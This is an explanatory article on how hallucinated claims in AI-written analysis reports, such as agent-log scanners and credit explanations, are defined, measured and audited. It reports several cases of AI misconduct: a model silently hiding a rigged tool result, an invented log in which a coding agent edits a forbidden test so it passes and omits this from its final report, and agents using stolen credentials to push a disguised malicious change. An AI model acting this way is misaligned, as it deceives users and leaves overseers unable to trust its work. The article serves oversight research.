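# Natural-language reports from AI analysis components and how their claims are audited for hallucination

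## What an analysis component reports, and what counts as a hallucinated claim

An analysis component is an automated part of a larger system that examines data and returns a finding. Some components return only a number or a label. Others use a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more of it) to write a report that explains in prose what the component found and on what grounds. Organisations mostly use such components when the data are too long or too technical for people to read, so whoever receives the report usually doesn't know what the data contain beyond what it says.

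The main worry about these reports is hallucination. A hallucinated claim is one that the source record (the data the component received) contradicts or does not support. Some researchers prefer the word "confabulation". To audit a report, a person or program splits it into claims small enough to judge one at a time and compares each with the source record.

### Three components and their records

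An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, using tools such as a code runner or a web browser. Its log of messages, tool calls and tool outputs is often far too long to read. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partner organisations, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) use "scanner" to mean any automated method that looks for patterns in such logs. In their worked example, agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges, and some had declined to take key steps. A search for words like "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals in other wording, so the researchers built a scanner in which a language model reads the whole log, picks one of four grades from no refusal to critical refusal, and explains the grade by citing particular messages. They warn that scanners sometimes report content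 that is clearly not in the log.

In credit scoring, the language model usually runs after the decision is made. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained a classifier to predict bad credit risk, then computed SHAP values, which estimate how far each feature of an application pushed the prediction up or down. A language model turned the three largest values into an explanation for the applicant. In one explanation, the most influential factor against the application was the length of the loan, which was 48 months, compared with an average of about 18 for approved applicants. The source record here is the prompt, which contained the applicant's data, the predicted probability and the SHAP values.

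One of the three examples describes another language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. People cannot read these numbers directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from that description alone. When they applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of a line of verse finishing "grab it", it produced descriptions that pointed to "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors now commonly use these tools on models before release. A checker can compare a description with the text the model was processing, but has no such direct test for a claim about the model's reasoning. Anthropic's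 *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that one description in the verse example attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the prompt, which did not contain it.

### Three questions about a claim

Faithfulness is whether the source record supports a claim, and factuality is whether the claim is true of the world. When a component gives a reason for its verdict, explanation faithfulness is whether that reason actually produced the verdict. People often confuse these properties, but a single claim can have one and lack another.

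Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe such a case from the testing of Claude Opus 4.6. A user posed an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked the model to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. As a report of what the tool returned, that answer is unfaithful, because the record contains 492. It is also factually correct, but it wrongly implies that the figure came from the tool. The researchers traced which internal signals drove the answer and found that a result the model had computed before calling the tool outweighed the tool's output. Someone checking the arithmetic would pass this claim, even though it hides the tool's error from anyone looking for broken tools.

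Faithfulness is usually the first property to check in an analysis component, since its job is to report what the data contain, mistakes included. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a document gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and an answer of 1998 is factually correct but unfaithful. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues tested how often models make such corrections silently. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with what models generally treat as true, and asked 22 models and training checkpoints for summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported the claim that disagreed in 66.7% of cases, 32 percentage points less often than the claim that agreed. Many of its failures were open refusals, which a reader can see. One version of the open model Tulu-3 70B failed in a worse way, silently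 reversing the source's claim in 46.9% of its summaries of documents containing misinformation or social bias. Zahraei and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for invented content and treat these reversals as a separate failure. The distinction matters little for an audit, where a reversed claim counts as hallucinated because it contradicts its record.

An explanation can be unfaithful even when every statement it makes about the record is correct. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) includes a moral dilemma in which doing nothing kills four men and acting kills four women. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing, and its explanation correctly noted that the numbers were equal and cited a principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to act, which the principle rules out. Only a second run with a changed input could expose this, because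 the explanation was consistent with the original scenario. Similarly, a credit explanation can report the SHAP values perfectly even if those values don't capture what drove the classifier.

### Kinds of error

The oldest division in the literature is between contradictions, which conflict with something in the record, and fabrications, which add something the record does not contain. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, uses the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for roughly this division and notes that extrinsic additions are often true. *HAD* (2025) applies a similar division to errors of world knowledge and puts invented entities in a separate category. In explanations of credit, education and employment decisions, Van den Bulck and colleagues found that the most common contradiction was to present a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the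 adverse decision. This made up 86% of all errors about the direction of a feature's influence. The researchers call the wider class "plausible falsehoods", which are hard to catch by reading because they are plausible.

Wrong numbers and names are treated separately here because a program can often find them. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) gave language models the full output of a credit card selection program and asked them to explain the selection. The models rounded amounts, flipped signs and named cards that the program had not chosen. In *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports*, which deals with forecasts of claims against South Korean housing guarantees, Kim and Hwang (2026) check separately for wrong directions, values, units, periods and features, and for historical cases presented in the wrong role. Even a small substitution can matter a great deal, as when a summary in *Evaluation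 of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" where the notes had "moderate".

Unsupported inference is harder to judge. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) asked doctors to rate summaries of 31 calls about suspected heart attacks, and defined hallucination as information that a listener could not verify in the recording. One summary gave a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, which nobody on the call had mentioned. The raters marked it down, although the inference was medically reasonable because the callers had mentioned confusion and a history of cirrhosis. The raters also found several cases where a summary listed a drug as given when the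 referring doctor was only considering it or had it ready. Both kinds of claim lack support in the call, but only the drug error seems likely to mislead the next doctor about what had been done. Wrenn and colleagues suggest scoring fabrication and valid inference separately in future, which seems right, since a checker can count both as unsupported and still record the type of each.

Overgeneralisation extends a finding past the cases that the record covers. "Always" and "never" are the obvious signs, and one counterexample in the record refutes either. A report can also overgeneralise by leaving out a qualification. Kim and Hwang check that a report keeps the required warnings about small samples, since without them a rate based on a handful of cases reads like a settled finding.

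### Omission, and the two basic measures

The remaining error is omission, or leaving out an important fact. It may well be the more common problem in medicine. In the chart-review study, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries and reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. The doctors who listened to the heart-attack calls also described more omissions than plain inaccuracies.

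Omission needs its own measure because the ordinary error rate cannot register it. That rate is a share of the claims in the report:

unsupported-claim rate = (checked claims that the source record does not support) ÷ (all checked claims)

A missing fact produces no claim, so it appears in neither number. A component could bring its rate down to zero by writing one safe sentence. The second measure therefore starts from the record:

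coverage = (important facts in the source record that the report mentions) ÷ (all important facts in the source record)

The checker needs to define what counts as important before reading the report, or they will tend to treat whatever it contains as important. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, defines an omission as missing information that was in the reference text and was necessary for safe and effective care. Van den Bulck and colleagues could define importance more easily, as the three features with the largest SHAP values. In their study, explanations by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, mentioned 97.0% of those features but gave the correct direction of influence for only 71.2% of the ones they described.

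Gupta had GPT-4o-mini write some explanations from the full evidence and others from a short summary of it. With only the summary, a larger share of the model's claims passed the checker (26.1% against 19.7%), but each explanation contained fewer passing claims (1.29 against 1.60). The model wrote less and so had less to get wrong. The checker also rejected claims that cited the wrong type of evidence, so these percentages don't estimate the rate of hallucination. Still, the pattern is a good reason to distrust an error rate published without a measure of what the report left out.

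### Why the errors occur with the data in front of the model

A language model generates likely text, and what is likely depends on its training as well as its prompt. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to get there too, because training text often pairs short distances with walking. In their mathematical account, the odds of the wrong answer rise as the wrong association becomes more frequent in the training data relative to the right one. The derivation assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two answers, so it assumes much of its conclusion. Their experiments are more persuasive. On 2,925 questions asking which of two similar scientists fits a description,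 error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations, and many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

Van den Bulck and colleagues saw the same thing in explanations of refused promotions. One to five years of work experience counted in the employee's favour in every case, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 explanations, commenting that longer experience goes with stability. They also identified a second mechanism in the student cases. In a third of these, all three main features pointed towards passing, although the classifier had flagged the student as at risk. Two of the models then described strengths as weaknesses, apparently because the prompt asked them to explain a decision that the evidence did not seem to justify. Any component that has to defend a verdict could make the same error.

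Training can also contribute to hallucinated claims. The activation-describing tool is trained only to write descriptions that help rebuild the activation, and that objective does not directly penalise false details. Zahraei and colleagues found that the gap between agreeable and disagreeable sources grew most during preference training, when developers teach a model which of two answers people prefer.

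Using a stronger model does not reliably solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of five models on the direction of influence, at 98.6%, but it also had the largest gap on sources it had reason to dispute. A low error rate on credit data is weak evidence of how a model will report on a log full of false or dangerous statements.

### An invented example

The log and report below are invented. In the 30-message log, a user asks a coding agent to fix parse_date, a function in dates.py that fails on leap days.

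| Messages | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user describes the fault and tells the agent to leave the tests unchanged |
| 2–7 | The agent lists the files and opens dates.py and the test file |
| 8–9 | First test run: 11 of 12 tests pass, and the leap-day test fails |
| 10–13 | The agent edits dates.py twice |
| 14–15 | Second test run: the leap-day test fails |
| 16–19 | The agent edits dates.py twice more |
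| 20–21 | Third test run: the leap-day test fails |
| 22 | The agent writes that the expected value in the leap-day test looks wrong |
| 23–24 | The agent changes that value in the test file |
| 25–26 | Fourth test run: all 12 tests pass |
| 27 | The agent writes that it has updated the leap-day test |
| 28–29 | The agent opens dates.py once more, without editing it |
| 30 | The agent tells the user that all tests pass, and does not mention the changed test |

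A scanner reads the log and writes a report of six claims.

| Claim in the report | What the log shows | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent edited the test file. | It did, at message 23. | Supported |
| 2. The agent ran the tests three times. | It ran them four times. | Wrong number |
| 3. The agent wrote, "I'll just make the test pass." | No message contains these words. | Fabrication |
| 4. The agent changed the test to deceive the user. | The log shows the edit and a stated reason for it, but does not establish a motive. | Unsupported inference |
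| 5. The agent never mentioned that it had changed a test. | Message 27 mentions it. The claim holds only for the final message. | Overgeneralisation |
| 6. The function now handles leap days correctly. | The test passed only after its expected value changed. | Unsupported inference |

Claim 6 might be true. If the original test contained a mistake, the function may have been right since message 19. But the log does not contain enough evidence to tell, so the claim is unsupported either way.

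Five of the six claims lack support, so the unsupported-claim rate is 5/6, or 83%. For coverage, suppose the auditor listed four important facts beforehand: the user said to leave the tests alone, the leap-day test failed after each round of edits to dates.py, the test file was edited, and the tests passed only after that edit. The report mentions only the edit to the test file, so coverage is 1/4, or 25%. Deleting claims 2 to 6 would reduce the unsupported-claim rate to zero but leave coverage at 25%, and the reader would still not know that the user had forbidden the edit.

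## What a written report gives that a score does not

One reason for an analysis component to write a report is that a reader can learn little from a score about what produced it. A score still has advantages, since even a short report can contain many errors. A score takes fewer resources to produce, is quicker to read and cannot misquote a log.

### One score, several causes

Tests of AI agents show this most clearly, because their usual result is a pass rate, the share of tasks an agent completes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that pass rates can mislead in three ways. An agent may pass by taking a shortcut or fail because the test is broken, its pass rate may not predict how useful it is in real work, and it may do something dangerous along the way that the pass rate doesn't show. The coding agent in the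 invented log above would have counted as a success, because all 12 tests passed at the end.

The UK AI Security Institute found several such problems when it studied 6,390 agent runs. Nine models from two unnamed developers, released between February 2024 and May 2025, each made ten attempts at 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, hacking exercises in which the agent must find a hidden string called the flag. Each agent worked on a virtual Linux machine with five tools, one of which submitted a proposed flag for checking. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, ran out of room for text or used 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Newer models had higher pass rates, and the newest from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

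The researchers then read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and found that the models failed in different ways. Model B4 often refused outright, typing its refusal into the tool meant for flags. A1 wrote that it had exhausted every approach, A4 kept switching between approaches, and B1 repeated the same tool calls. Simple counts confirmed the problem with B4. About 30% of its logs were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the agent's messages in those logs were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 runs. The researchers also found a possible fault in their own setup. They had set reasoning to "high", but the reasoning models from developer A hardly used it.

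B4's pass rate therefore partly measured its willingness to try the tasks, and the institute concluded that it could not judge B4's ability on tasks the model had never attempted. The study gives no corrected pass rate because the researchers did not fix the refusals and rerun the tasks.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a research organisation, built Docent, a tool that searches agent logs for faults and unexpected behaviour. They applied it to runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o on InterCode, a benchmark that evaluators often use to assess cyber risk. The agent kept calling software packages that were missing from the test environment. Transluce reports that adding the packages raised the solve rate from 68.6% to 78%, which removed about three in ten of the failures. Anyone relying on the first figure would have underestimated the model's hacking ability, which is more dangerous than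 overestimating it.

Both cases are stronger evidence for reading logs than for having a machine write about them. The institute's scanner used GPT-4.1 to check one message at a time for a given statement, under an instruction not to discuss its answer, so it produced labels rather than reports. The researchers had already found most of the categories by reading, and they used the labels to count how often each occurred. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a similar use of human reading for coding agents. METR's reviewers judge whether a project could accept the agent's code without substantial extra work, and sort the failures into five kinds, including missing core functionality and inadequate testing. Written reports from a component are meant to provide some of what human reading does, at a scale that human readers can't manage.

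### Findings that nobody asked for

A score measures only what someone chose in advance to measure. Docent's search of the InterCode logs also turned up a run in which GPT-4o, after failing repeatedly, produced nonsense about "chestnut facts", which nobody would have written a check for. In the institute's logs, A1 gave up on one task with a message that opened "My dearest friend". The researchers later scanned A1's messages for fun and found idiomatic or emotional language in about 30% of them. Another chance observation was more useful. While reading, the researchers noticed that some models wrote long messages of resignation as they stopped using their tools. They then plotted message length against tool calls and found the same pattern across ten unsolved tasks.

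Written reasons can also reveal that a component is checking for the wrong thing. Suppose a scanner is meant to flag refusals by the agent, but it flags a message in which a web server refused a connection. The label alone would look the same as a correct one. If the scanner adds "the server refused the connection", a reader can see that the refusal wasn't the agent's.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan and justifies the diagnosis by pointing to a blemish outside the lung. Fok and Weld think such obviously bad explanations are rare, because an AI's mistakes usually come with plausible ones. Even when the explanation is bad, the patient may still have cancer, and a doctor who sets the program's answer aside has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

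### Reasons that people can contest

A stated reason gives the person affected by a decision something to dispute. A loan applicant who learns that the 48-month term counted against them can correct the term if it was entered wrongly, or ask for a shorter loan. With only a predicted probability, the applicant would not know to do either.

In some settings the law requires reasons. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, expressly treats failure to reach a qualifying score as an insufficient explanation. A lender that uses a classifier must still name the principal factors, however complicated the model is.

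The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, includes what Fok and Weld call a "right to explanation" for automated decisions that may significantly affect a person. Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a more explicit right. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone and are based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, points out.

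It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 in late 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the obligations for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027. However, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* locates the postponed requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and warns against assuming that every deadline moved. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Section 1, which was postponed, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. Relying on that argument would be unwise, especially as the data-protection right already applies.

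These duties make errors in the explanation more serious. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini often presented an applicant's strength as a weakness, which could lead the applicant to fix the wrong thing.

### Experiments on readers

The earliest large experiments tested critiques, in which a model lists the faults in a piece of work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries of short texts (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People with access to the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. In deliberately misleading summaries, they also found the planted flaw 50% more often.

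OpenAI repeated the idea with computer code two years later. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, spent around 50 minutes on each review. A model called CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did, but it also reported far more bugs that did not exist. Coverage again traded off against the unsupported-claim rate, since longer critiques identified more real bugs but also reported more nonexistent ones, and models that reported more nonexistent bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

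Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments. Their finished reviews were about as comprehensive as the model's own and contained fewer invented bugs. That is encouraging, but the contractors had the code in front of them, and most of it was short. Someone who receives a report on an 800-message log would find it much harder to identify and delete false claims.

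Fok and Weld's main argument is that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the reader verify the answer. They measure success by complementary performance, which means the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. If an AI answers only "yes" when asked whether a maze has a way through, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can check the answer in a few seconds by tracing the line. Tracing can confirm the answer but not refute it, because a faulty path does not prove that no path exists. By contrast, an AI that judges a film review to be positive can explain its process by highlighting the words that influenced it, but the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the judgment is right.

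Fok and Weld tabulate 29 comparisons from earlier studies. The explanation allowed verification in only five, the same five that achieved complementary performance that could be credited to the explanations. This match is weaker evidence for their theory than it looks, because they proposed the theory to explain these same results.

Newer experiments provide a better test. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages a search program ranked most relevant, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

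| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Correct judgements | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in acceptance is large. Only 70% of the answers were right, so people who read explanations accepted too many, and they caught significantly fewer of the errors than either other group. The design put explanations at a disadvantage in one respect, because the researchers had prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, while telling participants that a different AI would check the answer. Still, a component that explains its own verdict does much the same thing as that model.

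In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about it and gives a verdict. To test the parts of an explanation separately, they showed different parts of its output to people judging 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence. Search results with quoted evidence raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and no other combination improved it significantly. The evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy further, to 86%, when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided readers when it was wrong. In a later round with more practised participants, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output, including the AI's confidence,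 lowered accuracy.

Explanations seem to do less harm when the evidence is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to accept an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents one click away. Those who also got a written explanation did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts than those who got only the verdict and a certainty figure, but fewer of them opened every document (55–57%, compared with 83%). *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers. Where the evidence is placed probably matters a good deal, because Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies only 10–28% of people followed links to outside sources.

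In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the result most favourable to explanations. They gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, along with answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw the AI's written reasoning scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer and 47.0% for those who saw its probabilities. The reasoning also helped people catch the AI's mistakes, but they still failed to correct more than half of its wrong answers. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

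This could be support for Fok and Weld, since a reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question, but their table lists written reasoning on logic questions, from an earlier study, among the explanations that do not allow verification. Cohen and colleagues also used expert-written explanations from previous research, and people who read those scored only 55.5%. Whether a text allows verification seems to depend on the writing as well as the task, and the theory provides no way to tell in advance.

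### The case against written reports

The simplest objection to written reports is their cost. The UK AI Security Institute paid about £30 to ask one yes-or-no question about every agent message in 90 failed runs. At that rate, asking one question across all 6,390 runs would cost around £2,100, or somewhat less, since the 90 runs had used their full token budget. A written report costs more because the model has to produce more text and someone then has to check it. Skipping the check would save money but leave the reports unsafe to use.

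A more serious objection is that prose can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% and left their confidence about the same. Seeing its explanation then raised their confidence, but their accuracy stayed flat at 48.8%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar result for 28 participants who tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. With the model's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

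The largest of these studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), gives the strongest reason for concern in safety work. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including agents' plans that might be unsafe and conversations that might involve deception. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the items that Sonnet got wrong by itself, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On detailed plans that were unsafe, it fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, an overseer who sees an AI's rationales can lose much of the ability to catch that AI's mistakes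 even when average accuracy barely changes.

Careful human authors also make errors in prose. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute's short account of the 6,390 runs, attributes a 10% refusal rate to one agent and a 30% rate of policy warnings to another. The full write-up attributes both figures to the same model, B5. It also reports a 30% refusal rate for B4, which the short account leaves out. A reader would have to open the full write-up to notice the error.

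The remaining objection is that many tasks need only a calibrated score, meaning, for example, that the component is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Jain and colleagues used such a score to decide who should judge each sentence. Their AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that agreed. When confidence was above 0.62, they kept the AI's verdict. Otherwise, they used the majority verdict of several people. On 1,918 sentences, this method was right 89.3% of the time without anyone having to read an explanation, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for the people alone. But the best result, 91.3%, came from using the score to choose which sentences people judged and showing them the quoted evidence.

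This success has not carried over to harder tasks. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best rule for each, the combined answers averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the people or the model alone. Yet choosing the right answer whenever either Sonnet or an unassisted person had it would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. Calibration was not enough, because a score must also separate right answers from wrong ones. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

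A score may also be the best anyone can offer when the outcome is partly random, as in Fok and Weld's example of predicting whether someone will reoffend. No explanation can let a reader verify such a prediction when it is made, so a fluent explanation mostly makes it more persuasive. However, Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions and allow that explanations may be more useful for finding faults in a system or auditing it, which is the purpose of many analysis components.

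### Choosing a score, a report or both

A score alone is enough when the question is fixed in advance, the next step depends only on a threshold, and tests on known cases have shown the organisation that the score separates correct results from incorrect ones. The tests have to use the same kind of data that the component will process. If the law entitles someone to reasons, a score alone is not enough, however accurate it is.

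When nobody yet knows what to look for, an auditor should start by reading written reports on a small sample alongside the underlying logs. The auditor can then turn recurring problems into labels and use a scanner that needs less compute to count them across the whole set, much as the UK AI Security Institute did after its manual review.

A score and a written report are both worth having when a person will decide individual cases and can open the source record. The score should select the cases, and the report should quote its evidence before giving any verdict, with links to the original. If the reader lacks the time or access to check the claims, the organisation should act on a tested score or have someone else check the report first.

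## Writing reports so that each claim can be checked

Whoever sets up an analysis component decides what data it receives, whether its reasons come before its verdict, and what evidence it must attach to each claim. These choices largely determine whether someone can check a claim in seconds or has to reread the whole log.

Much of the practical advice comes from people who build log scanners. Dubois and colleagues collected it in a guide but acknowledge that much of it rests on informal experiments and anecdotes. Controlled studies support some of this advice and complicate the rest.

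### What the component may see

A component cannot support a claim about something missing from its record, and it is easy to leave something out by accident. The UK AI Security Institute and the software group Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source library for scanning agent logs. Meridian Labs' documentation page *LLM Scanner* explains that the scanner removes system messages by default. These messages hold the developer's standing instructions to the agent. If the instructions forbid editing tests and the agent edits one, a scanner on the default setting lacks the information to identify the violation.

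The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used language models to look for cheating in its tests of AI agents. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the models struggled to tell from a log whether the agent had solved the task, and on hacking challenges they also raised false alarms about unintended solutions. When CAISI gave the models the outcome and the intended solution along with the log, they became significantly more reliable at spotting unintended solutions.

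Extra context can also bias a component. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave a grading model a random score, presented as an earlier grade for the same work, and concluded that prior scores compromise a grader's independence. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) attached misleading labels to the material models were judging, and the models frequently wrote explanations that rationalised the labels. Structured prompts reduced the effect, although the study covered only summarisation and reported no confidence intervals. It seems sensible to give a component facts about the task but withhold earlier opinions about the answer.

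The agent's own account is harder to withhold, because it is part of the log. METR met this problem when it investigated how OpenAI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used to read the logs, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocuous description, and the model's write-up did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive.

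The question you ask the component also matters. Transluce's *Best Practices* warns that language models are more likely to hallucinate when the data cannot answer the question. A scanner can establish from the invented log shown earlier whether the agent changed a test, but if asked why, it may guess at the agent's motive.

Designers also have to decide how much of a log to give a scanner at once. Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting long logs, since scanners often perform poorly on them, but their own refusal scanner reads whole logs because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. A scanner that read only the opening messages would report a refusal and miss the later compliance.

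### Explanation before or after the verdict

Most language models write one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so an explanation written after the verdict can only justify it, not influence it. Dubois and colleagues recommend asking for the explanation first because they think this makes the reasoning more faithful, reveals confusing instructions and makes the verdict easier to verify. They expect less benefit with models that already reason at length before answering, as many current models do.

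The experimental evidence is mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that grading models were less consistent on both easy and hard material when told to give a verdict without an explanation. This supports asking for an explanation, but it doesn't show that the order of the explanation and verdict matters.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tests whether models check facts more accurately when they give the justification before the verdict. Putting the justification first raised accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% for LLaMA 3.1 and from 86.2% to 89.0% for LLaDA, but lowered it from 89.5% to 88.0% for Qwen3. Unlike most language models, LLaDA fills in its whole answer over several passes rather than from left to right. It settled on a verdict in the first few passes and completed the justification afterwards, whichever order the prompt requested. The order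 of justification and verdict in a report is therefore weak evidence of how the component reached its verdict.

Putting the explanation first can also make the output harder for a program to read. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found that this order made vision-language models' answers noisier and harder to extract, although further training largely removed the problem. Asking for the explanation first is still a reasonable default, as long as nobody treats the order as proof that the explanation is faithful.

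### Message numbers

If a scanner claims content is present when it clearly isn't, Dubois and colleagues recommend making it cite the relevant part of the log, for example by line number. They report that this reduces false claims and helps people review the results, but they don't measure by how much.

The designer can number each message in the prompt and tell the component to put the number of the supporting message beside each claim. A program can then confirm that the message exists and give the reader a link to it. If the component reads only part of a log, the messages should keep their original numbers. Transluce's *Reading Steps* describes a tool that keeps them, so that a citation from the last five messages still leads to the right place in the full log.

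A citation can exist and still not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated research reports by 14 language models and found that their links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three measures for every provider. When the models searched more, accuracy fell while the links looked as good as before, so an audit that only counts working citations would miss the decline.

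Some claims can't be supported by citing a single message. For example, "The agent never mentioned that it had changed a test" depends on every message in the log. For a claim like this, the report should give the range of messages that the component searched, so that a checker can look for a counterexample.

### Verbatim quotation

A quotation is easier to test than a citation, because a program can search the record for the exact words. In the invented report, the scanner attributed the sentence "I'll just make the test pass" to the agent. A text search would have shown that the sentence was not in the record.

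A failed search does not prove fabrication. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a database of facts about plants and animals in which a language model attached quotations to about 5.4 million entries. A program found 90.12% of the quotations word for word in the expected text. Up to 246,000 of the roughly 536,000 failures may have occurred because the model took its evidence from a field the program did not search. Others failed because the database stores quotation marks differently.

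Looser matching avoids some of these false alarms. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether a research paper's ideas are new, accepts quotations that approximately match the source. If the system labels an earlier paper as refuting a claim of novelty but cannot verify the quotation, a program downgrades the label to "cannot refute". However, approximate matching might accept a quotation that has lost the word "not".

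A verbatim quotation may support only part of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to support every clinical claim with a verbatim quotation. A program checked the wording of the quotations, and a language model judged whether they supported every detail of the claim. When the support was only partial, the researchers searched the sections the answering model had read for the missing evidence.

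| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
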